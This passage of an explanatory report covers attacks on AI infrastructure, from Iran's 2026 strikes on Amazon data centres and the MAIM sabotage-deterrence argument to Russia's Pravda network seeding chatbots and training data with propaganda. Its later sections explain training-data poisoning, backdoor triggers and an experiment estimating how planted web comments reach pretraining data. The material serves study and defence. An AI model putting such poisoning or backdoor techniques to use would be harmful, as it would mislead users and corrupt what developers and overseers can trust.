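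The motive for hidden sabotage is also weak. It would not give Iran the public display it sought at Aramco and Stryker. Russia might like to slow American developers, but it is about a year behind them and would gain little from a delay of a few weeks. However, a successful attack would look like an engineering failure, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried.

### Power, cooling and fire

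Sandworm used hacking to cut off electricity in western Ukraine in 2015 and in Kyiv in 2016. The substation it disabled in Kyiv was carrying about as much power as a large AI data centre uses. The grid company switched to manual control and restored the supply within 75 minutes. An AI developer that lost power for that long would lose any training progress since its last checkpoint and might frustrate a few customers, though many data centres have backup generators.

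An attack on the cooling system would probably achieve little more than cutting the power, because AI chips slow down or switch off when they overheat. To destroy them, hackers would also have to defeat the protective systems. Sandworm tried and failed to do something similar in Kyiv, with software that could have switched off the devices that protect grid equipment. Russian hackers have cut power before, but destroying a data centre's equipment by hacking remains conjecture.

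Arson is simpler than hacking a control system because the recruit does not need to understand the system, and a burned transformer can take many months to replace. The fires at the Leyton warehouse and the IKEA shop show that Russia can find people who will burn a commercial building for a modest fee, sometimes because of what is inside it. A data centre is harder to attack than a warehouse because it has guards, cameras and fire suppression, but the power lines and building sites around it are more exposed. Using amateurs also means that they, rather than their handlers, would go to prison if caught.

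None of these arsonists attacked an AI company, and the campaign has concentrated on European countries that support Ukraine. Most frontier AI computing is in the United States, where Russia has much less of a record of hiring arsonists. An AI data centre in Poland or Germany would better fit the campaign's pattern of targets, especially if it served Ukraine's army.

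## Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres in 2026

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Both belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power and storage. Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed the strikes in their own name this time, without a front persona. They also published a list of further targets and attacked Amazon again in the following months. Armies had long tried to hack or jam each other's data centres, but according to Egypt Independent, physical attacks on them are new to 2026.

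### What Iran hit, and when

Press accounts disagree about the dates, but Amazon's notices to customers settle most of them. Objects struck one of the UAE sites at about 4:30 p.m. local time on 1 March and started a fire, according to a notice quoted in Khaleej Times' *Amazon data centre in UAE confirms fire incident, services impacted*. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) puts the strike before dawn, probably because Amazon gave the time as 4:30 a.m. Pacific time.

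Amazon first reported errors in Bahrain just before nine o'clock local time on 2 March, according to Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), a time-stamped copy of the company's notices. Early on 3 March, Amazon confirmed that drones had "directly struck" two of its sites in the UAE and that another had hit close enough to a site in Bahrain to damage it.

Iran's direct hits on the data centres in the UAE were probably deliberate, though the near miss in Bahrain may have been an accident. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, says it is highly likely that Iran chose the UAE sites on purpose, because its drones had been hitting other Gulf targets fairly precisely and data centres are large buildings.

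On 23 March, the networking company Alkira noticed problems in another part of Amazon's service in Bahrain, which it recorded in its incident log, *Issues with AWS services in the ME-CENTRAL-1 Region* (2026). Reuters linked the disruption to drone activity, but Amazon did not list it as a new event, according to w.media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* (2026). It is unclear whether anything hit a building that day.

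On 1 April Iran struck Bahrain again. The Financial Times, relying on one unnamed person, reported that the attack damaged Amazon's operations (Pattanaik, 2026, *Amazon's Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say*). Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed a fire at a company's premises but did not name the company. The Revolutionary Guards also claimed to have hit an Oracle data centre in Dubai, but bne IntelliNews could not verify this (*IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres*). Egypt Independent dates the first Bahrain attack to 30 April, which is nearly two months too late and is the date of an Amazon notice about the damage.

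A ceasefire followed, but fighting resumed in July. On 21 July the Guards said they had destroyed Amazon's main Bahrain site with cruise missiles. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) found no independent confirmation the next day. By early August Egypt Independent cited satellite images of extensive damage, though it is hard to tell from them how much of it dated from April. The United States had by then attacked an Iranian data centre in response, and the two countries had attacked at least five data centres between them, according to the article.

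The true number may be higher. The investigative group Bellingcat found evidence that the UAE's authorities repeatedly played down the effects of Iranian drones, according to the German broadcaster DW. The owner of a private data centre could also keep quiet about a strike, whereas Amazon had to explain to customers why their services had stopped.

### The damage

Amazon divides each of its data centre regions into "availability zones", sites with separate power supplies, so that a fire at one should leave the others running. The March strikes crippled two of the three zones in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon lost a second Bahrain zone in April, after which the whole region went offline. Amazon wrote that the Bahrain damage "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand".

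On 15 September Amazon told customers that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones, according to the notice quoted in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). Amazon is still trying to recover what it can from the other two UAE zones. CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* reports that the company has not disclosed how much data it lost or how many customers lost data.

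Most customers probably lost little data. Those in Bahrain had about a month between the loss of the first zone and the second, and Amazon says most of them moved out in that time. Customers who lost data for good had no copy elsewhere. Service interruptions were more widespread, and the March strikes knocked out banking apps across a region of 50 million people, according to Responsible Statecraft.

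Amazon has given no date for reopening either region. In notices copied in Sentivel's *Is Amazon Web Services down?*, it promises news about the UAE "in the coming months" and about Bahrain in early 2027. As of December, a campaign that began with a handful of drones has kept Amazon's UAE region from working reliably for nine months and its Bahrain region from working at all for about eight.

Amazon can afford the repairs. Haranas reports that its cloud business had revenue of $42.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and that the company plans $220 billion of capital spending this year. Amazon has not published the cost of the repairs, but even a hypothetical $2 billion bill would equal only a little over three days of that spending.

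### The reasons Iran gave

The Guards have given several explanations for the strikes, all of them military. They told state media that the first strikes were meant to identify the data centres' role in the enemy's military and intelligence work, according to Euronews (2026). On 11 March the Iranian news agency Tasnim published a list of "Iran's New Targets", which included offices and data centres of Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia, IBM, Oracle and the defence software company Palantir in Israel and the Gulf. Tasnim justified the list by saying that a wider war had widened the range of "legitimate targets" (Adnkronos' *From Amazon to Microsoft, US Big Tech in Tehran's crosshairs* (2026)). The list had 29 sites, according to Egypt Independent.

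bne IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations* (2026) reported that on 31 March the Guards accused American technology and AI companies of being "the primary element in designing and tracking assassination targets" and threatened 18 firms by name. The Guards struck Bahrain the next day.

Iran said it fired the July missiles in revenge for an American strike on Darkhovin, a nuclear power station under construction in south-western Iran, and because Amazon provides cloud computing for American military intelligence. The two reasons are compatible, since the strike on Darkhovin would explain the timing and Amazon's contracts would explain the choice of target.

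Amazon shares a Pentagon cloud programme worth up to $9 billion with Google, Microsoft and Oracle, but it is much less clear whether its data centres in the Gulf did any of this work. Responsible Statecraft argues that the cloud serving Gulf banks was processing targeting data at the same time. It cites reports that American forces used Anthropic's Claude, which runs on Amazon's computers, to help identify targets in Iran. But Amazon has more than twenty regions, or groups of data centres, around the world, and built two of them for American government work, so the Pentagon's use of Amazon does not show that its data was in Bahrain.

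Iran may not have known what the sites were for either, if the Guards really did strike them to find out. Andrew Reddie, who teaches public policy at the University of California, Berkeley, told CNN that one data centre can hold both military and ordinary commercial data, with nothing on the outside to distinguish them. He added that, to Iran, Amazon "might as well have an American flag painted all over it".

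### Economic pain as the aim

Many outside analysts think the military explanation was mostly a justification. Iran also bombarded its neighbours' refineries, oil exports and tourist attractions, although none of these processed targeting data. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* says Iran attacked the Gulf monarchies to press the United States towards a ceasefire. On this reading, Iran could not match American air power, so it hurt America's rich and exposed partners until they wanted the war to stop. The Middle East Institute's *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans* says Iran aimed to make investors question whether the Gulf was stable enough to invest in.

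The July strike is the most useful evidence for choosing between these explanations. By then Amazon's Bahrain region had been offline for months and most of its customers had left, so the missiles could have interrupted very little military computing or banking. They could still hurt Amazon's chance of rebuilding and discourage others from building nearby. They also let Tehran announce that it had targeted a famous American company after Darkhovin.

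The evidence about Iran's motive for the March strikes is more mixed. Iran may have believed that American targeting software ran in the data centres, or it may have wanted to frighten investors. Either motive would explain the strikes, and the same strike could have served both purposes.

### Whether Iran was aiming at AI

Iranian planners had AI in mind. Most of the places on the Tasnim list were there because they developed AI or coordinated cloud services in the region, according to Euronews' *‘Enemy technology infrastructure’*. In April Iran's armed forces released a video threatening Stargate UAE, a huge AI data centre that OpenAI and its partners are building in Abu Dhabi. It included a map of the site captioned "Nothing stays hidden from our sight". The location was not public at the time, and two people familiar with the project told Reuters the map was right, according to The Straits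 Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

But the 18 firms that the Guards threatened in March also included JP Morgan, Boeing, Tesla and GE, so being American and important seems to have mattered more than making AI. The data centres that Iran hit were general-purpose. Amazon reported failures in storage, databases and rented computers, which banks and delivery apps rely on, but mentioned no AI service.

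There is no public report that Iran hit Stargate UAE, which is near Al Dhafra Air Base. The base hosts American troops, and Iran attacked it during the war, so Iran had weapons that could reach the area. It also knew where the Stargate site was. Iran may have seen little point in bombing a half-built campus with few chips in it, or air defences around the base may have prevented a strike. Either way, the evidence suggests that Iran treated AI as one more reason to regard American technology companies as legitimate targets, and did not set out to destroy AI computing in particular.

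### The Gulf's AI plans after the strikes

The strikes have made AI projects in the Gulf more expensive and more complicated, but they haven't stopped them. Stargate UAE is the first phase of a campus planned to use five gigawatts of electricity, led by G42, an AI company that the UAE's national security adviser controls. This phase costs $30 billion and will use one gigawatt, of which 200 megawatts should start up this year. In September six people told Reuters that the UAE was revising the rest and would probably spread the campus across the country, put parts of it underground and add air defences. Reuters could not establish how the changes would affect the cost or the schedule. G42 said that work was going as planned.

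The first phase's one gigawatt would be a significant but small share of the world's AI computing power. An Nvidia H100 chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so one gigawatt could power about 700,000 of them. That is about 3.5% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that existed worldwide in May 2026. Newer chips do more computation with the same electricity, so the real share would be larger. By the same H100-based estimate, the 200 megawatts due this year would be less than 1%.

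OpenAI's commitment to the campus is unclear. It was expected to take a fifth of the capacity but had not signed a lease by September, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. On 2 November its chief executive, Sam Altman, signed agreements in Abu Dhabi on energy, government and investment, including one to deploy AI agents across the state oil company. OpenAI is also seeking money from Middle Eastern investors for a very large funding round (Al-Monitor's *OpenAI's Altman signs UAE energy, government deals amid Gulf funding push* (2026)). This gives it a good reason to sound committed to the Gulf, so the agreements are weak evidence that it would put its most valuable chips there.

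Insurance costs for data centres have risen sharply. Joe Macejak of the insurance broker Marsh told CNN that some clients were reconsidering their projects and that some insurers would not cover certain risks. An owner without insurance would have to bear the risk of an Iranian missile strike on a building that costs billions. A government with oil money can bear that risk more easily than a bank lending to a developer.

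This may be why local and foreign investors have reacted differently. Jacopo Pichelli, who advises data centre operators in the region, said that the war had not deterred local investors, and that some foreign investors were going ahead while others preferred to wait (Bloomberg's *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war* (2026)). The Middle East Institute concludes that the campaign to scare off capital failed. That conclusion may be premature, since some foreign investors are still waiting and the UAE is redesigning its flagship project. Soliman (2026), in *Iranian Attacks Need Not Change the Gulf’s AI Ambitions*, also disputes the view in Washington that AI work should move out of the region.

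The war isn't the only cause of delay, and some of the caution now blamed on Iran would have come anyway. Just Security notes that before the drone strikes, Saudi officials had begun to emphasise applications of AI over training new models, and the UAE's AI minister was already describing a measured expansion.

### The case for deterrence by sabotage

A year before the war, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the threat of such attacks could help keep the peace. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data-labelling company Scale AI at the time.

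*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state whose AI became far better than anyone else's might be able to dominate every other state, and that a state that lost control of such an AI would endanger them all. Rivals would therefore see a bid for that kind of AI as a threat to their survival. They could also sabotage it, because an AI project depends on large fixed buildings, a great deal of electricity and employees who can be bribed or hacked. If each government expects its rivals to sabotage a bid for dominance, it has less reason to make one. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

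The sabotage would escalate in steps. A government would start by spying on a rival's project and might then secretly tamper with a training run. If that failed, it could openly hack the power supply or cooling and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. To keep the arrangement stable, Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to make clear what would provoke them, build large AI sites far from cities, and be open enough about their projects that nobody attacks an ordinary chatbot service by mistake.

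The comparison with nuclear weapons is weaker than the name suggests. A nuclear deterrent works by punishment, so its owner only has to survive the other side's missiles and fire back. Sabotage has to stop the project in time. Most of the objections follow from this difference.

Critics doubt that a government would know when to act. A missile launch is visible from space, but an AI project could pull ahead through a better training method without any visible change to its building. Supporters reply that a big project employs many people, uses a visible amount of power and leaks. The SVR's record of reading other organisations' email lends that reply some support. But the leaks would have to be detailed enough for a government to tell a dangerous breakthrough from ordinary progress. If they weren't, a nervous government could attack too early or too late.

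Another objection is that sabotage would not work for long, because the developer would keep copies of its model, spread its chips over more sites and bury some of them. Supporters answer that the attacker can strike again, and that a project delayed by a few months each time will struggle to get far ahead of everyone else. This depends on the lead being short compared with the delay, and on the attacker being able to repeat the attack.

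The threat may also be too dangerous to be believable. Bombing an American or Chinese data centre would be an act of war against a country with nuclear weapons, and a government might rather lose an AI race than risk that. Hendrycks and his co-authors would answer that this is why the early steps are quieter, and that a government facing permanent domination would accept risks that otherwise look mad. That depends mainly on how sure its leaders would be that domination was coming. Politicians who disagreed about whether advanced AI was six months or ten years away, or whether it would be decisive at all, would find it very hard to order the strike.

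### What Iran's strikes add to that argument

The strikes strongly support the claim that data centres are easy to damage. Philip Wray of the insurer MSIG USA told CNN that they are effectively giant warehouses full of expensive equipment, and that owners can do little to harden them against bombs and drones. Amazon, one of the richest companies in the world, has needed more than nine months to repair a few data centres.

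The strikes affected customers less severely than buildings, since most customers restored their work elsewhere. An AI developer might not be able to do the same, because training a leading model takes tens of thousands of scarce chips working together, while a bank's software can run on almost any rented computers. Justin Copie, whose company is an Amazon partner, told Haranas that people don't realise how scarce computing capacity is. A developer with a safe copy of its half-trained model might still wait months for somewhere to finish training it.

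That danger shrinks if the developer has several sites. Suppose an attacker destroys one of five equal sites used for a training run, and the software can spread the work among the other four. A 100-day run would then take 125 days. To cause a longer delay, the attacker would have to hit several sites at about the same time. Iran hit Amazon's sites in both Bahrain and the UAE within a day, although they were hundreds of kilometres apart, but both were near Iran.

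The strikes are poor evidence about deterrence, because Iran was not trying to stop a training run. There is no sign that anyone was training a frontier model in the buildings it hit. Iran wanted its enemies to stop bombing it and killing its officials. It made that demand on 31 March, backed it with a threat against 18 companies and carried out the threat within a day. Pressure on the Gulf states may have helped to bring about the ceasefire that followed, but the damage to oil exports surely added much more to that pressure than the damage to Amazon. In July, after the ceasefire, American aircraft were attacking Iran every night.

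Iran's threat to Stargate UAE didn't stop construction, but that doesn't count against MAIM, which assumes that a government can avoid sabotage by limiting its AI programme. Iran was not offering to leave the site alone if OpenAI slowed down. The only concession that would have made the owners safer was their country's part in the war. Iran's strikes show that data centres can become targets for reasons unrelated to how advanced their AI is, and a developer can't prevent such attacks by showing restraint.

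The strikes also show how unequal such an exchange can be. The United States responded by hitting an Iranian data centre, but Iran had far less to lose. America's partners in the Gulf plan eight to ten gigawatts of AI computing, according to the Middle East Institute, and Iran has nothing comparable. MAIM is easiest to imagine between the United States and China, because each has a large AI industry to protect.

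### American sites, and peacetime

Most frontier AI computing is in the United States, about 9,000 kilometres from Iran and far beyond the range of any missile Iran has fired. To hit it, Iran would need people or weapons already in the country. This is possible in principle, as Ukraine showed in June 2025 when it smuggled drones into Russia on lorries and used them against air bases thousands of kilometres from the front. But Iran has far fewer smuggling routes and helpers in the United States than Ukraine had in Russia. Without such an operation, Iran would be left with hackers and hired arsonists, who do less damage.

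Distance protects sites in the United States from Iranian strikes, but any site an American company builds in the Gulf or Israel is within reach. The companies on Iran's list are the ones most likely to build there.

Peacetime probably protects the sites even better than distance does. Amazon opened its Bahrain region in 2019 and its UAE region in 2022, and Iran had drones that could reach each of them from the time it opened. There is no public record that Iran attacked either before the war began, but it then hit both countries within two days. American cloud companies had military contracts in the earlier years too. The difference was that Iran was now being bombed, so it had little more to lose by attacking an American company.

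One precedent is the drone and missile attack on Aramco's oil plant at Abqaiq, Saudi Arabia, in September 2019. The United States and Saudi Arabia blamed Iran, which denied it, and Yemen's Houthi movement claimed responsibility. If the accusation was right, Iran was willing to strike a neighbour's most valuable industrial site without an open war, as long as somebody else claimed responsibility. A data centre in the Gulf would make a similar target in a future crisis. But if Iran did attack Abqaiq, it did so when American sanctions were severely restricting its own oil exports. Iran has no AI industry, so a strike on a data centre would not be retaliation in kind.

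The same reasoning applies to Russia and North Korea. Russia has missiles that could reach any data centre in the United States, and North Korea can hit those in South Korea and Japan. Firing one would start a war that neither has shown any wish for, and slowing an AI company would be a strange reason to start one. That would change only if either government came to believe that a rival's AI was about to leave it defenceless, a fear that Hendrycks and his co-authors expect great powers to have. Russia is more likely to reach that conclusion, because it has the spies to watch American laboratories closely and is too far behind to catch up on its own.

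Stargate UAE in Abu Dhabi is probably the AI site most at risk from an open military attack over the next year or so. Iran already knows where it is, but the site was still under construction when Iran published its map in April. At the project's average cost per megawatt, the 200 megawatts due to start up this year would cost about $6 billion. Once the chips are running, a strike would do far more damage than it would have done in the spring.

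## Russia's Pravda network and the poisoning of training data

Someone who wants to change what a chatbot tells its users may need only a website. A Russian operation called the Pravda network ("pravda" means "truth") publishes millions of pro-Kremlin pages, and several research groups think it aims them at AI models more than at people.

### A news network with few readers

The network began in April 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*. By early 2025 NewsGuard, an American company that tracks false news, had counted about 150 sites covering 49 countries in dozens of languages. About 40 are in Russian and have web addresses that refer to regions of Ukraine. The sites copy Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers and do no reporting of their own.

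The French government agency VIGINUM exposed the Pravda network in February 2024, calling it Portal Kombat. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual model whose developers excluded the network's sites from its training data, describes this and notes that the EU has since sanctioned the sites.

The American Sunlight Project, a research group, estimated that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, about 9,900 a day, or 66 for each of the 150 sites. Copying at that rate must be largely automatic, and few people would want to read the result. The group concluded that the network was aiming at chatbots.

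There is some direct evidence of intent. John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, told a meeting there in January 2025 that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". The Cipher Brief's *AI Summaries Are Susceptible to Manipulation* quotes leaked documents about shaping what AI systems will later "know" about the war and NATO. But people who run influence campaigns exaggerate their success to protect their budgets, so Dougan's claim is better evidence of intent than of success.

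It is unclear how directly the Russian state controls the network. NewsGuard calls it Kremlin-backed, while the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) uses the more careful term "state-adjacent".

### Retrieval, training and hidden triggers

Text on the web can reach a chatbot's answers through retrieval, in which software searches the web while the chatbot is answering and gives the model some pages along with the user's question. A false page can therefore affect answers on the day it appears. The developer can stop this by blocking the site, because pages fetched this way don't change the model's weights.

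Text can also get into training data, which developers gather and filter months before they release a model. Developers routinely change a finished model's answers with further training, but they have to know which answers need changing. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) therefore goes too far in arguing that once false material is in the weights, the only remedy is to train the model again from scratch at great expense.

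Planted training text can also install a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model behave in a chosen way whenever a certain phrase, called the trigger, appears. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so ordinary tests miss the backdoor. A backdoor is useful to someone who can later put the trigger in the model's input, whereas a propagandist wants every user to get the false answer.

### How often chatbots repeat Russian claims

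Nearly all the published studies of chatbots and Russian propaganda concern retrieval, and their results range from 5% to about 70%.

The best-known figure comes from *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025), for which NewsGuard asked ten leading chatbots about false claims that the Pravda network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time. According to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*, they identified the claim as disinformation in 48.2% of answers, and 18.2% of answers were inconclusive.

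Seven weeks later, researchers at universities in Manchester and Bern got a much lower figure. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, asking each question four times from each city. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim. A total of 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site, but only four of those used the site to support the false claim.

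The British think tank Demos studied a different Russian source, the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights organisation that Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group, founded in 2021. The EU and the United States have sanctioned it. The researchers took 50 claims from ten of the foundation's articles, including one that Ukraine puts dead soldiers into meat products, and tested five companies' models on them in English, German and French (Nilsson-Julien, *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*). In *AI Manipulation*, Miller (2026), who led the work, gives the total as 3,000 answers. In 16.6% of them, the model endorsed the foundation's claims or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate. In another 30.9%, it discussed the subject without mentioning that the source was under sanctions.

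The highest figures are in the Global Disinformation Index (GDI) report *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). GDI asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets ignore. Claude repeated the claim in 70% of its 128 answers and Mistral in 71%.

| Study | Models | Questions about | What counted | Share of answers |
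|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | Ten chatbots | False claims spread by the Pravda network | Repeating the claim | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, October 2025 | Four chatbots | 13 Kremlin claims, most of them obscure | Supporting the claim | 5% |
| Demos, 2026 | Five models | 50 claims from a sanctioned foundation | Endorsing the claim or treating it as legitimate | 16.6% |
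| GDI, October 2026 | Two models | Claims with little mainstream coverage | Repeating the claim, even with a warning | 70% and 71% |

Much of the gap comes from what the researchers counted. GDI asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not. Claude answered that Russia's defence ministry had said so, that every report it found came from Russian state media, and that it could find no independent confirmation. A careful journalist would write roughly the same thing, but the answer still counts as repeating the claim. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it, or about 20% of all its answers. For Mistral, the figures were 48% and about 34%. Across the four studies, the share of all answers that presented false claims as true ranges from 5% to 34%, which is still wide but much less puzzling.

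The choice of questions also affects the results, but it can't explain all of the difference between them. GDI chose subjects on which good sources are scarce, so its figure was bound to be high. But ten of the 13 questions in the Manchester and Bern study were also narrow, and five came from NewsGuard itself. Wording may account for some of the difference. According to *Haversack of RAG*, a post on the blog flyingpenguin, NewsGuard confirmed to a Swiss newspaper that it wrote its questions so that the chatbot only had to agree with a falsehood already in them. Alyukov and colleagues complain that NewsGuard published neither its full questions nor its scoring rules, and that it mixed up answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged one. The second complaint may be unfair, because The Decoder's breakdown has a separate category for flagged answers, but nobody outside NewsGuard can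 check.

Timing is another possible reason. NewsGuard's report got a lot of attention, and developers had seven weeks to react to it before the Manchester and Bern test. In May 2025 NewsGuard found that some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda sites (Sadeghi 2025, *AI and Data Voids*).

The overall rate also depends on which chatbots a study tests. In the Manchester and Bern study, Gemini supported the false claim in 13.5% of its answers, while the other three chatbots together did so in about 2% of theirs. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported the claim. A study with more chatbots like Gemini would have reported a much higher rate. Demos tested some small or old models, including one that OpenAI says it has since retired and never offered in the public version of ChatGPT.

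NewsGuard sells AI companies corrections to false claims, so it benefits when the problem looks large. None of the four studies sampled the questions people really ask, so they can't show how often an ordinary user encounters Russian propaganda. The true rate is probably far below 5%, because few people ask about obscure Kremlin stories.

The studies do prove that influence through retrieval happens. Chatbots cited the network's pages as sources, and DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found the same independently. A controlled experiment also shows that retrieved text can change a model's answers. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) gave models articles from different countries' state media and asked about territorial disputes. The answers moved towards the claims of the country whose media the models had read, and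 the effect was strongest for articles in English, which governments write for foreigners.

### Data voids

Alyukov and colleagues think data voids explain their results better than deliberate manipulation does. A data void is a subject with so few reliable pages that unreliable ones dominate a search. All 34 citations of Pravda sites came in answers to narrow questions. NewsGuard's questions produced 14, and the other 20 came from questions the researchers had matched to particular Pravda stories, such as claims about laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. The three questions on widely debunked claims produced none in 96 answers. The researchers argue that if the network had manipulated the chatbots successfully, its pages would have turned up across all kinds of questions.

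That argument is good evidence against broad influence but weak evidence against manipulation, because a propagandist can create a data void by inventing an event. In January 2025 Russian state media reported that a Danish pilot called Jepp Hansen had died in a Russian strike while training Ukrainians. No such pilot existed, so until the Danish military denied the story, a search would have found almost nothing else about him. Several chatbots repeated the story as fact, according to Sadeghi. The network also copies each story onto dozens of sites, which makes a single falsehood look like several reports. Alyukov and colleagues accept that somebody may create a void on purpose.

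Data voids mostly explain where this kind of propaganda works. Journalists covered the massacre of civilians at Bucha heavily in many languages, and NewsGuard found that every chatbot it tested except DeepSeek correctly blamed Russia. DeepSeek gave the Chinese government's position. Russia can therefore gain little on the subjects that matter most to public opinion, but more on claims about fighting over individual villages and on invented scandals. Some of these scandals spread widely, and members of the US Congress repeated one set of false stories about Ukrainian officials buying yachts and villas with Western aid.

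Small languages have more data voids, and *The Times* of London and a Nordic research group found chatbots especially likely to cite Pravda sites in Gaelic, Finnish, Swedish, Danish and Norwegian. Blocking the sites only partly helps, because the network keeps adding new ones and other outlets carry the same stories. Some chatbots dropped Pravda sites in 2025 but kept repeating the claims from other Russian sources.

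### Forty thousand pages

Most developers train on at least some data from Common Crawl, a public archive that copies about two billion web pages each month. DFRLab found that the archive held 37 pages from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 by November 2025.

The 40,000 pages are a running total over many crawls, so they should be compared with the total number of pages in many crawls. Twelve monthly crawls contain about 24 billion copied pages, and the network's share of those is about one in 600,000, compared with one in 50,000 if the same total were measured against a single crawl. The one-in-600,000 estimate is rough because the archive copies many pages more than once, but the network's English pages are clearly a tiny part of the whole.

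The Pravda network's 40,000 pages are also a small part of the Russian propaganda already in English web data. Li and colleagues found 8.26 million English pages from Russian state outlets in FineWeb, a cleaned dataset built from Common Crawl's copies of the web from 2013 to 2025. That is about 200 times as many pages as the network's, and would still be about 100 times as many if half of the state outlets' pages were duplicates. RT and similar outlets publish openly, for free and in large volumes, so Russia has little need for a covert network to get its views into English training data.

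The network republishes Russian state media articles under other names. A developer who removes RT's own pages from its training data would still collect an RT article from a site that sounds like local news. Chinese state media articles have also spread through other sites. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched a large Chinese training collection and found 3.1 million documents with long passages matching state-coordinated news. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site.

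Their results also show that a small overall share can hide a much larger share on particular topics. State-coordinated text made up 1.64% of the whole Chinese collection but between 3% and 24% of the documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions. A Pravda story that is one page in 600,000 overall could still be most of the training text about an invented pilot. Reputable publishers make this worse by blocking AI companies' crawlers. Pages from state-controlled outlets rose from 39% of all state and public media pages in English crawls in 2013 to 93% in 2025, and Li and colleagues attribute the latest jump mainly to independent broadcasters opting out.

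Developers filter Common Crawl's data before training on it, so a page in the archive may never reach a model. DFRLab tested whether Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, could complete articles from their opening text. The model reproduced almost word for word a 2023 RT article about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, which Common Crawl had copied at least 17 times. It could not reproduce anything from Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although the archive held nearly 10,000 pages from one of Doppelgänger's sites. Meta may have filtered those pages out, or each may have appeared too rarely in the training data for the model to memorise it.

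DFRLab could not run the test on the Pravda network, since Llama's training data ends in December 2023 and the network published most of its pages later. So researchers have shown that the network's pages are in the crawls, but not that they are in a leading model's weights. Even if a model recites an article, that is evidence only that the article was in its training data. A model can reproduce an RT article word for word and still call it false when a user asks.

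The Institute of the Estonian Language ran the best comparison of what models have absorbed, asking 60 models 75 questions about 14 Russian propaganda themes. According to *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026), the models had no web search, so the scores reflect training alone. The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* reports that Anthropic's Claude models did best and Mistral's came in the bottom third. A Claude model judged the answers, though human experts had checked its scoring. The results can't show why Mistral's models did worse. Planted pages are one possible cause, but developers also differ in how they filter data and in how they train a finished model to handle loaded questions.

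### What planted text does to a model

Several experiments have directly measured the effect of false or slanted training text. Waight and colleagues gave Llama 2, an older open-weight model that had seen little Chinese, further training on news scripted by the Chinese government. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Training on ordinary Chinese web text also made its answers more favourable, but to a lesser degree. Messing, a co-author, repeated the study's tests of commercial models on current ones, which recited far more state-media phrases than the older models had.

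This is good evidence that state text in training changes political answers, but it doesn't show that 6,400 pages on the open web would be enough. Llama 2 was trained on those articles in a concentrated final stage, whereas a Pravda page is one among billions. The researchers also think that Chinese state media's influence on commercial models has so far been unintentional. Beijing fills its own media with state messaging for domestic reasons, and the models pick it up in training.

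Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, came closer to an outsider's position. They considered an attacker who posts comments on other people's websites, and simulated the attack instead of posting anything. They estimated the chance that a comment would end up in training data in three steps:

- 3.4% of the pages in a Common Crawl sample had a comment section.
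- 71.9% of planted comments survived when software extracted the page's text.
- 5.5% of those pages then passed the filters for language and quality.

Multiplying the three gives 0.13%, which is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in one well-known training collection.

They then trained small models on web text mixed with slanted questions and answers that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When the slanted text made up 0.1% of the training data, the largest model's preference for the favoured company rose by 19 percentage points. Instruction tuning, the further training on example conversations that turns a raw model into a chatbot, cut that effect to 2.6 points. The smallest model kept 7.4 of its 18.6 points, so planted preferences seem to fade more in larger models. But even the largest model had only 1.3 billion parameters, which is tiny by current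 standards.

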